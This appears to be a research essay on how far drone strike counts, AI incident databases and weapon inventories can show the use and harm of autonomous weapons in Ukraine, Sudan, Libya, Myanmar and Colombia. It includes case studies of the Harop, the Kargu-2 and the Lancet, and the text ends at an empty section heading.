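*Death on Delivery*, a report on drones in Africa by the British research group Drone Wars UK, used ACLED's records from January 2021 to November 2024. The group searched for attacks that caused civilian casualties and were explicitly described as a "drone strike". It included attacks recorded only as an "air strike" if other reporting confirmed that a drone was involved, and left out those that remained ambiguous. Confirming a drone's involvement could take detailed investigation. After a strike killed at least 57 people at a camp in Dedebit, Ethiopia, in January 2022, Human Rights Watch analysts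 identified shrapnel from a type of warhead that Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones usually carry. The shrapnel is good evidence of which aircraft dropped the weapon, but it doesn't show how anyone chose the target.

### Where armed drones have spread

Event counts are more useful for showing where armed drones have spread. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The number of municipalities affected rose from 12 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Attacks per affected municipality rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, so most of the increase came from drones reaching new areas.

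Colombia's defence ministry counted 61 attacks in 2024 and 333 in 2025, a more than fivefold rise. ACLED's counts show a nearly fourfold rise. The two sources' counts may differ partly because ACLED merges attacks on the same place and day, but that can't explain 2023, when ACLED counted one attack and the ministry counted none.

Colombia is at the centre of a wider increase in armed-drone events in Latin America. Amaya (2026), in *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, cites an ACLED report of around 670 such events in the region since 2018. More than 72 per cent of them took place between January 2025 and 21 August 2026. Of the 182 municipalities affected, 97 were in Colombia.

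Sudan's figures show how much the choice of counting unit can hide. ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) reports 515 drone strikes in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 people. Events rose by 81 per cent from 2024 and deaths by nearly 600 per cent, so deaths per event rose from between one and two to just over five. Individual strikes may have become deadlier, the armies may have hit more crowded places, or more strikes may have fallen on the same place on the same day, which ACLED would have merged into one event. The two totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

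The UN Human Rights Office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths in Sudan from January to October 2026, including over 1,630 from drone strikes, according to a press release carried in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Drones caused more than 80 per cent of the deaths in the first half of the year and about 62 per cent in the next four months. But the Office also reported that drone attacks on power and fuel facilities had intensified, with 29 in just over two weeks from 20 October. These attacks cut off electricity for dialysis, surgery and water supplies, and a count of people killed directly by drones would miss most of that harm.

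Myanmar's rank for drone events depends on the unit counted. Su Mon Thant places it third in the world, after Russia and Ukraine. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, also uses ACLED data but places it second, apparently because he counts Russia and Ukraine as one war, whereas ACLED counts them as two countries. Arnold adds that one recorded event can include many drone flights. On 11 November 2024, for example, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an infantry base in the town of Meiktila. Under ACLED's rules, that would be one or two events, depending on whether the two bases count as the same place.

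### Civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verifies civilian casualties and sorts them by weapon. Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports the mission's finding that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025.

The toll has since grown much faster. The table below covers five months of 2026. The February and May figures come from the UN's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026) and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). The July and September figures come from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) and UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026), which report later updates by the mission. The October figures come from a Bulgarian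 news report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | 29% |
| May | 64 | 539 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

Short-range drones killed 382 civilians in these five months, almost as many as in the whole period up to April 2025. June set a monthly record for deaths and injuries from these drones, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), but the July total was higher.

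By October, casualties from short-range drones had fallen 45 per cent from their July peak, but this does not show that the technology is in retreat. The mission suggested that a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky might partly explain the fall in the Kherson region. The drones' share of casualties also fell because other weapons did more harm. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reports that civilian deaths from glide bombs doubled between September and October.

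The mission's categories do not give a total for drones, because it groups long-range drones with missiles as "long-range weapons". These weapons caused 55 per cent of civilian casualties in October. The mission's short-range drone category also includes drones other than the first-person-view (FPV) drones that dominate news from the front.

The mission also has little access to occupied territory. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths there in October, in addition to 59 in Russia, but the mission could not verify most of these claims. Its verified total included 12 deaths in occupied areas. Any civilians hit by Ukrainian drones would mostly be in places the mission cannot reach, which is a serious gap for studying AI because Ukrainian firms are among those selling terminal guidance.

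### Drones as a proxy for AI

Researchers who treat a drone strike as a sign of AI can count strikes in which AI played no part (false positives) and miss AI-supported strikes carried out with other weapons (false negatives).

False positives are probably very common when drone strikes on civilians are counted as indicators of AI risk. ACLED's *Witold Stupnicki on increased Russian “human safaris” in Ukraine* (2026) defines an FPV drone as one whose pilot wears goggles and watches live video from its camera. Stupnicki, an analyst there, describes three Russian attacks in the Nikopol district in early April 2026, on a market, a car and a passenger bus, that killed ten civilians within days. He considers them part of a deliberate campaign against civilians. If he is right, the people who ordered and flew these attacks chose their victims, and software that recognised civilians perfectly would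 have saved them only if it could overrule the pilot.

ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) provides similar evidence from Myanmar, where the army's jammers cut the link between a drone and its operator. The drone may then crash, return to its starting point or hover until its battery runs out. A small resistance group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones this way and went back to fighting on the ground. Drones that could find their targets without a pilot would have been harder to stop. In Latin America, the experts Amaya consulted knew of no reports of organised crime using drones that crash into their targets, the kind that terminal guidance is made for. The region's steep rise in drone events is therefore poor evidence that AI weapons have spread there.

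The wording of reports can make false positives hard to spot. *The war from the sky* describes the Myanmar army's kamikaze drones as hovering, identifying targets and then launching their own attacks. That could describe either an autonomous weapon or a drone with a person watching through its camera, and a keyword search of ACLED's notes could not distinguish the two.

False negatives arise because targeting software can be used with different weapons. If Lavender scores a man as a likely fighter and a piloted jet bombs his house, the attack appears among ACLED's air and drone strikes, but a search for "drone" would exclude it. If a ship fires a missile at a target that Maven helped to select, the attack falls in a different category. In the US strikes of February 2024, for example, a coder could not have told from the explosion in al-Qaim whether software had been involved.

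Suppose a war includes 1,000 drone strikes, 50 of them with AI guidance, and 200 strikes by piloted aircraft on targets proposed by AI software. A researcher who used drone strikes as a proxy for AI strikes would count 1,000 when there were 250. Only 5 per cent of those counted would involve AI, and the count would miss the 200 piloted strikes, which make up 80 per cent of the AI strikes.

There is no good reason to expect the errors in drone strike counts to stay the same over time, so the counts may not show even the trend in AI use. If jamming makes ordinary drones less useful, as it did for Myanmar's resistance, the number of strikes may fall. But jamming is also the reason Ukrainian firms give for adding terminal guidance, so the share of drones with AI could rise at the same time. Researchers cannot correct for this change because no public dataset records that share.

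To avoid both errors, a dataset would need the following details for each strike.

| What to record | Why it is needed | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon and what launched it | To separate drones from piloted aircraft and missiles | Investigators with wreckage, video or witnesses |
| Whether software steered the weapon, and from what point | To leave out drones that a person flew all the way | The unit that launched it, or engineers who examine the wreckage |
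| Whether software proposed the target | To include AI-supported strikes by any weapon | Targeting staff |
| Whether a person approved that target | To separate decision support from autonomous weapons | Targeting staff or the launching unit |

The dataset would have to list each strike separately. If twenty drones hit a village in a day and two had terminal guidance, a single yes or no on AI use for the whole village would be wrong for some of the strikes. The dataset would also need an "unknown" option separate from "no". Otherwise, uninvestigated strikes would look like strikes without AI. Even a military may have to answer "unknown", as US Central Command did when Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death.

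### How incident databases find and label AI in war

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it worked as of September 2025. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with concepts such as artificial intelligence, machine learning or facial recognition. One language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and each group gets its articles' most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles by different outlets, and checks whether the monitor already has an entry for the same case.

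The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from hazards. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. In a hazard, such harm has not happened but plausibly could. An incident does not require an error or a breach of law, so the definition covers an autonomous weapon that works as intended and lawfully kills an enemy soldier. A rise in military incidents could therefore mean that armies are using AI successfully more often.

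*AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons Cause Harm in Modern Warfare*, an OECD entry from November 2023, shows how inconsistent the distinction between incidents and hazards can be. Its 25 articles are mostly general pieces about how AI might transform war. The models labelled 13 of them incidents, eight hazards and four neither. Under the OECD's majority rule, the entry should be an incident, but it is labelled a hazard. The official explanation is that there is no specific harm event, although according to the entry's title and summary the weapons have caused harm. The explanation is identical to the one for a single article from Sky News Arabia.

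The same entry allows a rough test of the labels' reliability. Five outlets ran an article under the Spanish headline "La inteligencia artificial, nueva transformación para la guerra", or close variants of it. The models labelled three of the articles as incidents and two as hazards, so the labels agree in only four of the ten possible pairs. The outlets may have cut the text differently, and five articles are a small sample. Still, the labels disagree about whether anyone has been harmed, which is what they are meant to establish.

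The monitor labelled March 2026 reports about armed ground robots in Ukraine as an incident. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Armed Robots Used in Ukraine War Cause Battlefield Harm* gives the reason that robots with "part-autonomy and remote operation" had fired on enemy forces, injuring and killing soldiers. This fits the OECD's definition if AI contributed to the harm, but the explanation does not specify what the AI did. Software might have chosen the target, or it might have helped the robot drive around a crater while a person aimed and fired the gun.

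The 2023 entry, about weapons said to select and attack people without human intervention, is labelled a hazard, while the 2026 entry, about robots that people operate at least partly by remote control, is labelled an incident. The labels can still be consistent, because the OECD sorts entries by whether harm occurred. The number of incidents is therefore not a suitable measure of how much autonomy weapons have gained.

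The AI Incident Database relies more on volunteers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes it as crowd-sourced and media-sourced. People submit reports, usually news articles, and the database groups reports about the same case into one numbered incident. Incident 121 has four reports and concerns the possible use of a Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, in Libya. One of them, NPR's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), points out that the UN report behind the story did not explicitly say the drone had killed anyone. The entry's title includes the word "allegedly", but a simple tally of incidents would count the case the same as a confirmed one.

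Neither database can usually fill the gaps in ACLED's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only publicly available or volunteered information, most of it high-level. A news article may establish that an army owns a system and that people died, but it seldom contains the targeting logs needed to show how the two are connected.

### Why the entries cannot give a rate

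*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares an incident's route into a database to a funnel. Someone has to recognise a harm as an AI failure, the information has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definitions. The biases at these stages multiply. For example, if a shocking chatbot reply has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the four stages, it has a 66 per cent chance of being recorded. If the chances for a mistaken air strike are 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent, it has only a 0.8 per cent chance of being recorded. If both happened equally often, the database would contain about 80 chatbot cases for every mistaken air strike.

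Those percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to think that military cases are less likely than others to get through the funnel. According to the framework, the harms most likely to get through are dramatic, unmistakably AI-related and suffered by well-resourced English-speaking consumers. Harm to a family in al-Qaim meets few of these conditions. States may also suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, according to the framework. If the first articles about a strike do not mention AI, the OECD's monitor will probably not retrieve them. If an official reveals the role of software weeks later, the monitor may pick up that news instead, since it adds articles to an existing entry for only four days after the event.

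*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, likewise warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. The OECD's monitor does use other languages, and all 25 articles in the November 2023 entry come from Arabic, Spanish, Ukrainian or Russian coverage. But that entry is about a general worry over AI weapons, so it does not show that the monitor captures local reporting of individual strikes.

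Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger effect. In a war, a database could therefore cover a weapon's first use extensively but barely record its use once it becomes routine.

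Duplicates also inflate the count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on both databases and a third, warns that they may record related events separately and that its totals count reported incidents. The OECD accepts that articles published after its four-day window are likely to be recorded as separate events. One widely discussed strike could therefore have several entries while hundreds of others have none.

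The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises, just as the share of conflicts that involve AI can fall while the number of such conflicts rises. Neither figure measures whether AI-supported strikes have become more or less dangerous.

The databases record an unknown fraction of the harmful uses of AI and almost none of the uneventful ones, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. The OECD says that its models examine about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and find around ten incidents or hazards, although the same page elsewhere puts the daily average at 30. Ten in 1,000 would be 1 per cent of AI-related news events, but that percentage has no known relation to the chance that an AI-supported strike goes wrong.

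Mandatory reporting may eventually improve the count of civilian AI incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The armed forces hold the records of all strikes involving those systems, including those that went wrong.

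## Inventories of weapons with autonomous functions

Researchers can list the weapons that are able to find and attack targets by themselves more easily than they can count the attacks, because arms companies advertise what they sell, while armed forces keep their targeting logs secret. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, says in its handbook *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that independently verified accounts of their use in war are limited, but their manufacture and sale are well documented. Possession shows which forces could use these weapons. It is much less clear whether it shows which forces will use them, or how much harm would follow.

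### SIPRI's 2017 dataset

The largest inventory, Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (SIPRI, April 2017), covers 381 military systems from 12 countries with large arms industries. Each system has some autonomy in at least one of five areas: moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems or troops, and monitoring its own condition. Many have little to do with killing. More than half (195) were unarmed, and the most common autonomous function was movement, which often meant following coordinates that an operator had typed in.

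The researchers found autonomy in targeting in 154 systems, which they divided as follows.

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Finds targets for a system that is itself unarmed (one is of uncertain status) | 24 |
| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |

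Only the 49 systems in the last row clearly fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They make up 13 per cent of the whole dataset, or 28 per cent of the 175 armed systems. If all 31 unclear cases could also attack by themselves, autonomous weapon systems would make up 46 per cent of the armed systems.

Most of the 49 weapons protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. The American Phalanx gun, for example, checks whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the defended point and whether its speed falls within set limits. Engineers built the earliest automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, but ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticises the political debate for often treating autonomy in lethal weapons as a future development.

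Offensive weapons were much rarer. Boulanin and Verbruggen found four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. Their appendix lists five more, from American, British and German programmes, but governments had cancelled all five. They also found 17 active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, but armies were using only seven. An inventory of models can therefore include many weapons that no army uses.

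The inventory can also omit weapons that belong in it. The researchers excluded guided missiles because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. Yet an operator can assign Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile an area instead of a target. The missile then searches the area for armoured vehicles and attacks one without further instructions.

The choice of definition can change the total even more. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) found that official definitions emphasise different features. Britain's 2017 definition required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Probably none of the 49 systems would have qualified, because their software only compared sensor readings with stored templates.

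### Roff's degrees of autonomy

Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, had earlier tried to measure how much autonomy each weapon had. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, list 15 key variables. Fourteen take the value 0 or 1, depending on whether the weapon has a capability, and one, fire control, runs from 0 to 4. Roff combined subsets of the variables into three indices:

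- **Self-mobility** covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and staying in an area.
- **Self-direction** covers identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets.
- **Self-determination** covers deciding to attack, sharing information, setting goals, changing them and learning.

Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. For a set of yes-or-no variables, each variable's value is multiplied by its weight, and the sum of these products is divided by the sum of the weights. Roff meant the scores to show trends and relative differences. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), an article based on an interview with her, reports that most "smart" weapons score high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any are capable of self-determination.

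A weapon with a higher score is not necessarily more dangerous. If all the weights are equal, a weapon that can decide to attack but has none of the other four capabilities in its group scores 0.2 for self-determination. A weapon that shares information and plans its own route, but needs a person to decide on every attack, scores 0.4. The decision to attack therefore counts no more than route planning, even though it is what makes a weapon autonomous under most definitions.

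Roff's selection of weapons was very different from SIPRI's, although the totals are similar. Her dataset had 256 systems in one presentation and 284 in Conn's article. It included homing missiles, which a person normally has to aim and launch, and which Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* dates to the 1960s. But Roff covered only systems made and deployed by the five largest arms exporters at the time: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. That rule would exclude all four Israeli loitering munitions in SIPRI's dataset.

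### Later catalogues

The Future of Life Institute maintains Autonomous Weapons Watch, an online database of autonomous weapons in development or on sale, with their manufacturers. The institute's guide lists Anduril (United States), Norinco (China), STM (Turkey), Elbit (Israel) and Kalashnikov (Russia) as known makers. Because the database is organised by product and company, it is better evidence of what armies could buy than of what they own.

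It may also be hard to tell which function qualified a product for inclusion. The database includes the UTAP-22 Mako, an American drone shown on the guide's cover. Boulanin and Verbruggen had used the drone as an example of flying in formation, which is autonomy in movement. A reader would need separate evidence that the drone can select and attack targets.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 loitering munitions in more detail. It classes three as weapons against radars, eight against armoured vehicles and 13 against people. The autonomous weapons in SIPRI's dataset, by contrast, mostly shoot at missiles and rockets. But a person authorises strikes with most existing loitering munitions, according to Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*, so the 13 anti-personnel models should not all be counted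 as autonomous weapons.

Watts and Bode relied on public sources that they last checked in January 2023. They did not observe any tests, and they warn that they cannot know whether armies have fielded the autonomous features a model may contain. Their catalogue also predates much of the work in Ukraine. The Future of Life Institute cites a July 2024 report in *The New York Times* that start-ups there were rapidly developing drones that track and attack targets on their own. Cheap drones assembled by small firms are harder to catalogue than missiles that are advertised in brochures and at air shows.

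### Coding one weapon

The Harop, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), shows how much a coder has to decide.

The coder begins with what the weapon can do. IAI describes the Harop as a camera-guided weapon with a human "in-the-loop". It says the Harop flies itself to a holding area, and an operator then uses its video to choose a target. Analysts quoted by Watts and Bode say it can locate and attack targets without human intervention, for example by homing in on radar signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded both modes. Watts and Bode, however, list only cameras among its sensors, and the Harop could not home in on a radar without a radar seeker. Inspecting the hardware might show whether it has one faster than comparing brochures would.

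A coder who accepts that the weapon has an autonomous mode must then decide whether an optional mode is enough to classify it as autonomous. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that armies reserved the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. They also cite reports that Azerbaijan used the operator-controlled mode against Armenian forces in 2016. The coder would therefore enter "autonomous" if recording capabilities, but not if recording normal use.

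The coder must then enter a type of target. IAI designed the Harop to attack radars and air defences, but operators can use its cameras to attack many other things. An Armenian defence spokesman said that one hit a bus in 2016 and killed seven military volunteers. The entry should be "objects" if the column records targets the weapon finds by itself, but it must include people if the column records what the weapon has struck. The Orbiter 1K, another Israeli model, raises the same problem. SIPRI's researchers thought armies used its autonomous mode only against air defences, but Watts and Bode list it as an anti-personnel weapon.

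Even "selects" is open to interpretation. Roff asked whether the word in the American definition meant more than "detects". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that selection in military doctrine is a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates. People and an anti-radar munition each do part of the selecting, because people choose the area and the kind of signal before launch and the munition then selects the particular radar.

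Two careful coders could record the Harop differently, one as an autonomous weapon that attacks objects and the other as an operator-controlled weapon that has killed people. Even experienced researchers sometimes apply their categories inconsistently. SIPRI's appendix lists three robotic sentry guns under autonomous engagement, but according to the main text, two of them can only alert an operator, who then decides whether to fire.

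### Purchases and quantities

A weapon advertised in a company's brochure may have no buyers. Korea Aerospace Industries began developing a loitering munition called the Devil Killer in 2011. In 2014 a manager said that it was ready for production but had no customer, and by January 2023 it seemed to have disappeared from the company's website. Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 weapons still includes it.

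A purchase is firmer evidence because an army has been willing to pay, though contracts can fall through. The German army agreed in 2009 to buy Harops and helped to test a system that paired them with a surveillance drone, but Germany eventually decided against buying the system. Official targets are weaker evidence than purchases. The American Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but that target does not show how many were delivered.

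Records of purchases and production plans can also show quantities, which inventories of models leave out. Taiwan planned to build 104 Chien Hsiangs, anti-radar munitions that closely resemble Israel's Harpy. Ukraine bought its first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Ukraine's purchase was almost 100 times as large as Taiwan's planned production, but a list of models would show one entry for Taiwan and perhaps a handful for Ukraine.

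Ukraine produced about two million drones in 2024, so the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones purchased were equal to about 0.5 per cent of production. This suggests that AI did not yet guide most of Ukraine's drones. The figure does not measure the share of attacks that involved AI, because it compares purchases with production, and drones bought late in the year may not have flown until the next. AI-enhanced drones could also account for a different share of successful attacks. If they hit their targets three times as often as the others, 0.5 per cent of the drones would account for about 1.5 per cent of the hits.

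"AI-enhanced" can also describe drones with only terminal guidance, so the purchase does not show how many of the 10,000 could choose a target.

### Which states have them

The number of states with autonomous weapons depends mainly on which types count. The figures below come from Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 study.

| Type of weapon | Countries |
|---|---|
| Automatic or semi-automatic air defence | At least 89 |
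| Active protection for armoured vehicles | 10 |
| Robotic sentry guns | 4 |
| Loitering munitions with an autonomous mode | Between 6 and 13 |

The last figure is a range because SIPRI's appendix gives the number of users for each model: six for the Harpy, five for the Harop, and one each for two others. The total would be 13 if no country had more than one model, but could be as low as six if the same countries bought several. The other rows are also uncertain. For example, SIPRI's ten countries with active protection systems include the United States, which had developed such systems but had never formally fielded one.

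Lists of buyers also differ. Watts and Bode list five users of the Harpy and six of the Harop, while SIPRI lists six and five. One of their six Harop users is an unnamed Asian country, and they are confident that the Harop is in service in only three countries: Azerbaijan, India and Turkey.

Counts of states with armed drones vary for similar reasons. Some include only aircraft that can release a weapon and return, while others add loitering munitions. SIPRI's researchers left out loitering munitions that stay in the air for less than 30 minutes, which excluded the American Switchblade, but Watts and Bode include two versions of it. A state whose only armed drones were Switchblades would appear on some lists and not on others. Compilers must also decide whether to count weapons on order, and whether a shop-bought quadcopter that drops grenades is an armed drone. Whichever definition they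 use, the total will include states whose pilots choose every target.

### What possession predicts

Having an autonomous weapon does not by itself predict danger. Eighty-nine countries have automatic air defence, and Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes most older systems as defensive, often fixed in place near their operators and limited to certain types of target. Newer ones can cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex target profiles. A Phalanx defends the area around one ship, while a Harpy has a range of 200 kilometres. A better inventory would record the area and time over which each weapon can search, but these figures are uncertain. SIPRI gives the Harpy's flying time as two hours, and Watts and Bode give nine, a figure from the maker's website.

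Disasters involving defensive systems are not always caused by the systems' autonomy. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to reports cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency, but the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. An inventory would have listed the ship as having an autonomous mode, even though people made the decision to fire.

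Buyers do not always want the autonomy on offer. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company added modes that require or allow human control. The company says every user chose the mode in which a person must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. The US Air Force was also reluctant to have a loitering munition that it could not control at all times, and this reportedly contributed to the cancellation of one programme.

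These cases suggest that owning a weapon with autonomous functions is a poor predictor of using them when an army has time and a working link to its weapons. This may not hold in a war with heavy jamming, where an operator may have to choose between an autonomous attack and no attack. Most of the evidence about buyers' preferences also comes from manufacturers, who have reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers who want it and to emphasise human control to customers who are nervous about it. IAI's descriptions of the Harpy ("fully autonomous") and the Harop may be examples.

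An inventory entry for the Super aEgis II can quickly become wrong, because the gun's settings determine whether it waits for a person's order, fires under supervision or fires with nobody watching. An army that changed the setting, or installed new software on drones it already owned, could acquire autonomous weapons without buying anything. An inspector who counted the guns and drones at its bases would get the same total before and after.

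## Evidence that autonomous weapons have been used in combat

Investigators have to look at individual attacks to find out whether armies let their weapons choose targets. It is well established that armies have done so with older weapons, such as ships' anti-missile guns and the radar-hunting Harpy. The dispute is about newer drones that use machine learning to recognise vehicles or people. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces a 2021 article from The Verge in which Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, explained the difference. He said that a child walking down the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

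### A ladder of five claims

A report that an army "used an autonomous weapon" can mean any of five things, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon was present | Wreckage, serial numbers, delivery records | A photograph may be old or show a similar model |
| Someone fired it | Video of the attack, fragments at the site, launch records | Another weapon may have done the damage |
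| Its autonomous mode was on | Software logs, the operator's testimony, a wreck with no means of receiving commands | The mode may only have steered the drone |
| It chose the target itself | Logs of what the software detected, the orders for the mission, recovered code | A person may have picked the target before launch |
| The attack it chose killed someone | Bodies, witnesses, a way to tie the deaths to that drone | Artillery or piloted drones may have hit the same place |

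Outsiders can seldom show that the autonomous mode was on or that the weapon chose its target, because both depend on what a program did in a few minutes on a small computer next to a warhead. Kallenborn gave the example of the Kargu-2, the Turkish drone in the AI Incident Database's Libyan entry, which he said "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually" when it is used autonomously. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone that flies without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video. Investigators may learn little even from an intact computer, because Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it.

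It is often easier to prove that someone died than to prove that a program picked the target. Investigators may know exactly which drone killed a person but not whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described an offensive that the UN-recognised government had launched a year earlier against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel said that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

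The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom. The remark about connectivity describes what the drones could do without a link to an operator, but does not establish whether they had one during these attacks.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was among the headlines that appeared in late May 2021. It opened by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own" had attacked soldiers in Libya. Read literally, this means only that someone used a drone with that ability in an attack, but under such a headline, many readers would have understood that the drone had selected the soldiers itself. The article also said that the case would probably be the first of its kind "if confirmed", and that it was unclear whether anyone had died.

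Claims that people died in the drone attacks came partly from a misreading of the panel's report. The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the attacks. In the report, that phrase directly follows a sentence about Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and grammatically refers to them. The panel was probably describing the loss of missile launchers. Some soldiers may well have died with them, but the panel doesn't say so in that passage.

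Experts interpreted the panel's wording differently. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning had guided the attacks. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, responded that the drone could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by NPR, questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties.

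McDonald's reading is safer. The panel reported that government forces fired the Kargu-2 in Libya. It came close to asserting that the weapon's autonomous mode was on, but the passage gives no evidence from logs, wreckage or witnesses to support that. People still cite the case as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel's account supports only the claim that the weapon was used.

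### Russia's Lancet

Russia's use of the Lancet, a loitering munition made by the company ZALA Aero, is undisputed. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a figure of roughly 400 launches in September 2025 alone. However, it is uncertain what the Lancet's software does after launch.

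One Lancet operator said in an interview that in the last phase of an attack he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over and guides the drone to the target, even a fast-moving armoured vehicle. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that ZALA uses on its civilian drones. This link makes it more likely that he was describing a real product.

Video evidence is mixed. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. This miss is probably better evidence of autonomous steering than a hit would have been, because a pilot with a working video feed would be unlikely to turn away from the vehicle. Other footage shows a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian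 sea drone, and Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked like those of a drone under a person's direct control.

The Lancet therefore reaches the third rung at times, if "autonomous mode" includes terminal guidance. There is no good evidence that it chooses targets. In the attacks Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and sends its coordinates and image to the Lancet. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that locks onto a target chosen in this way is not an autonomous weapon, although it can still hit something nobody chose, as the debris pile shows.

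### Findings from Ukraine in 2025

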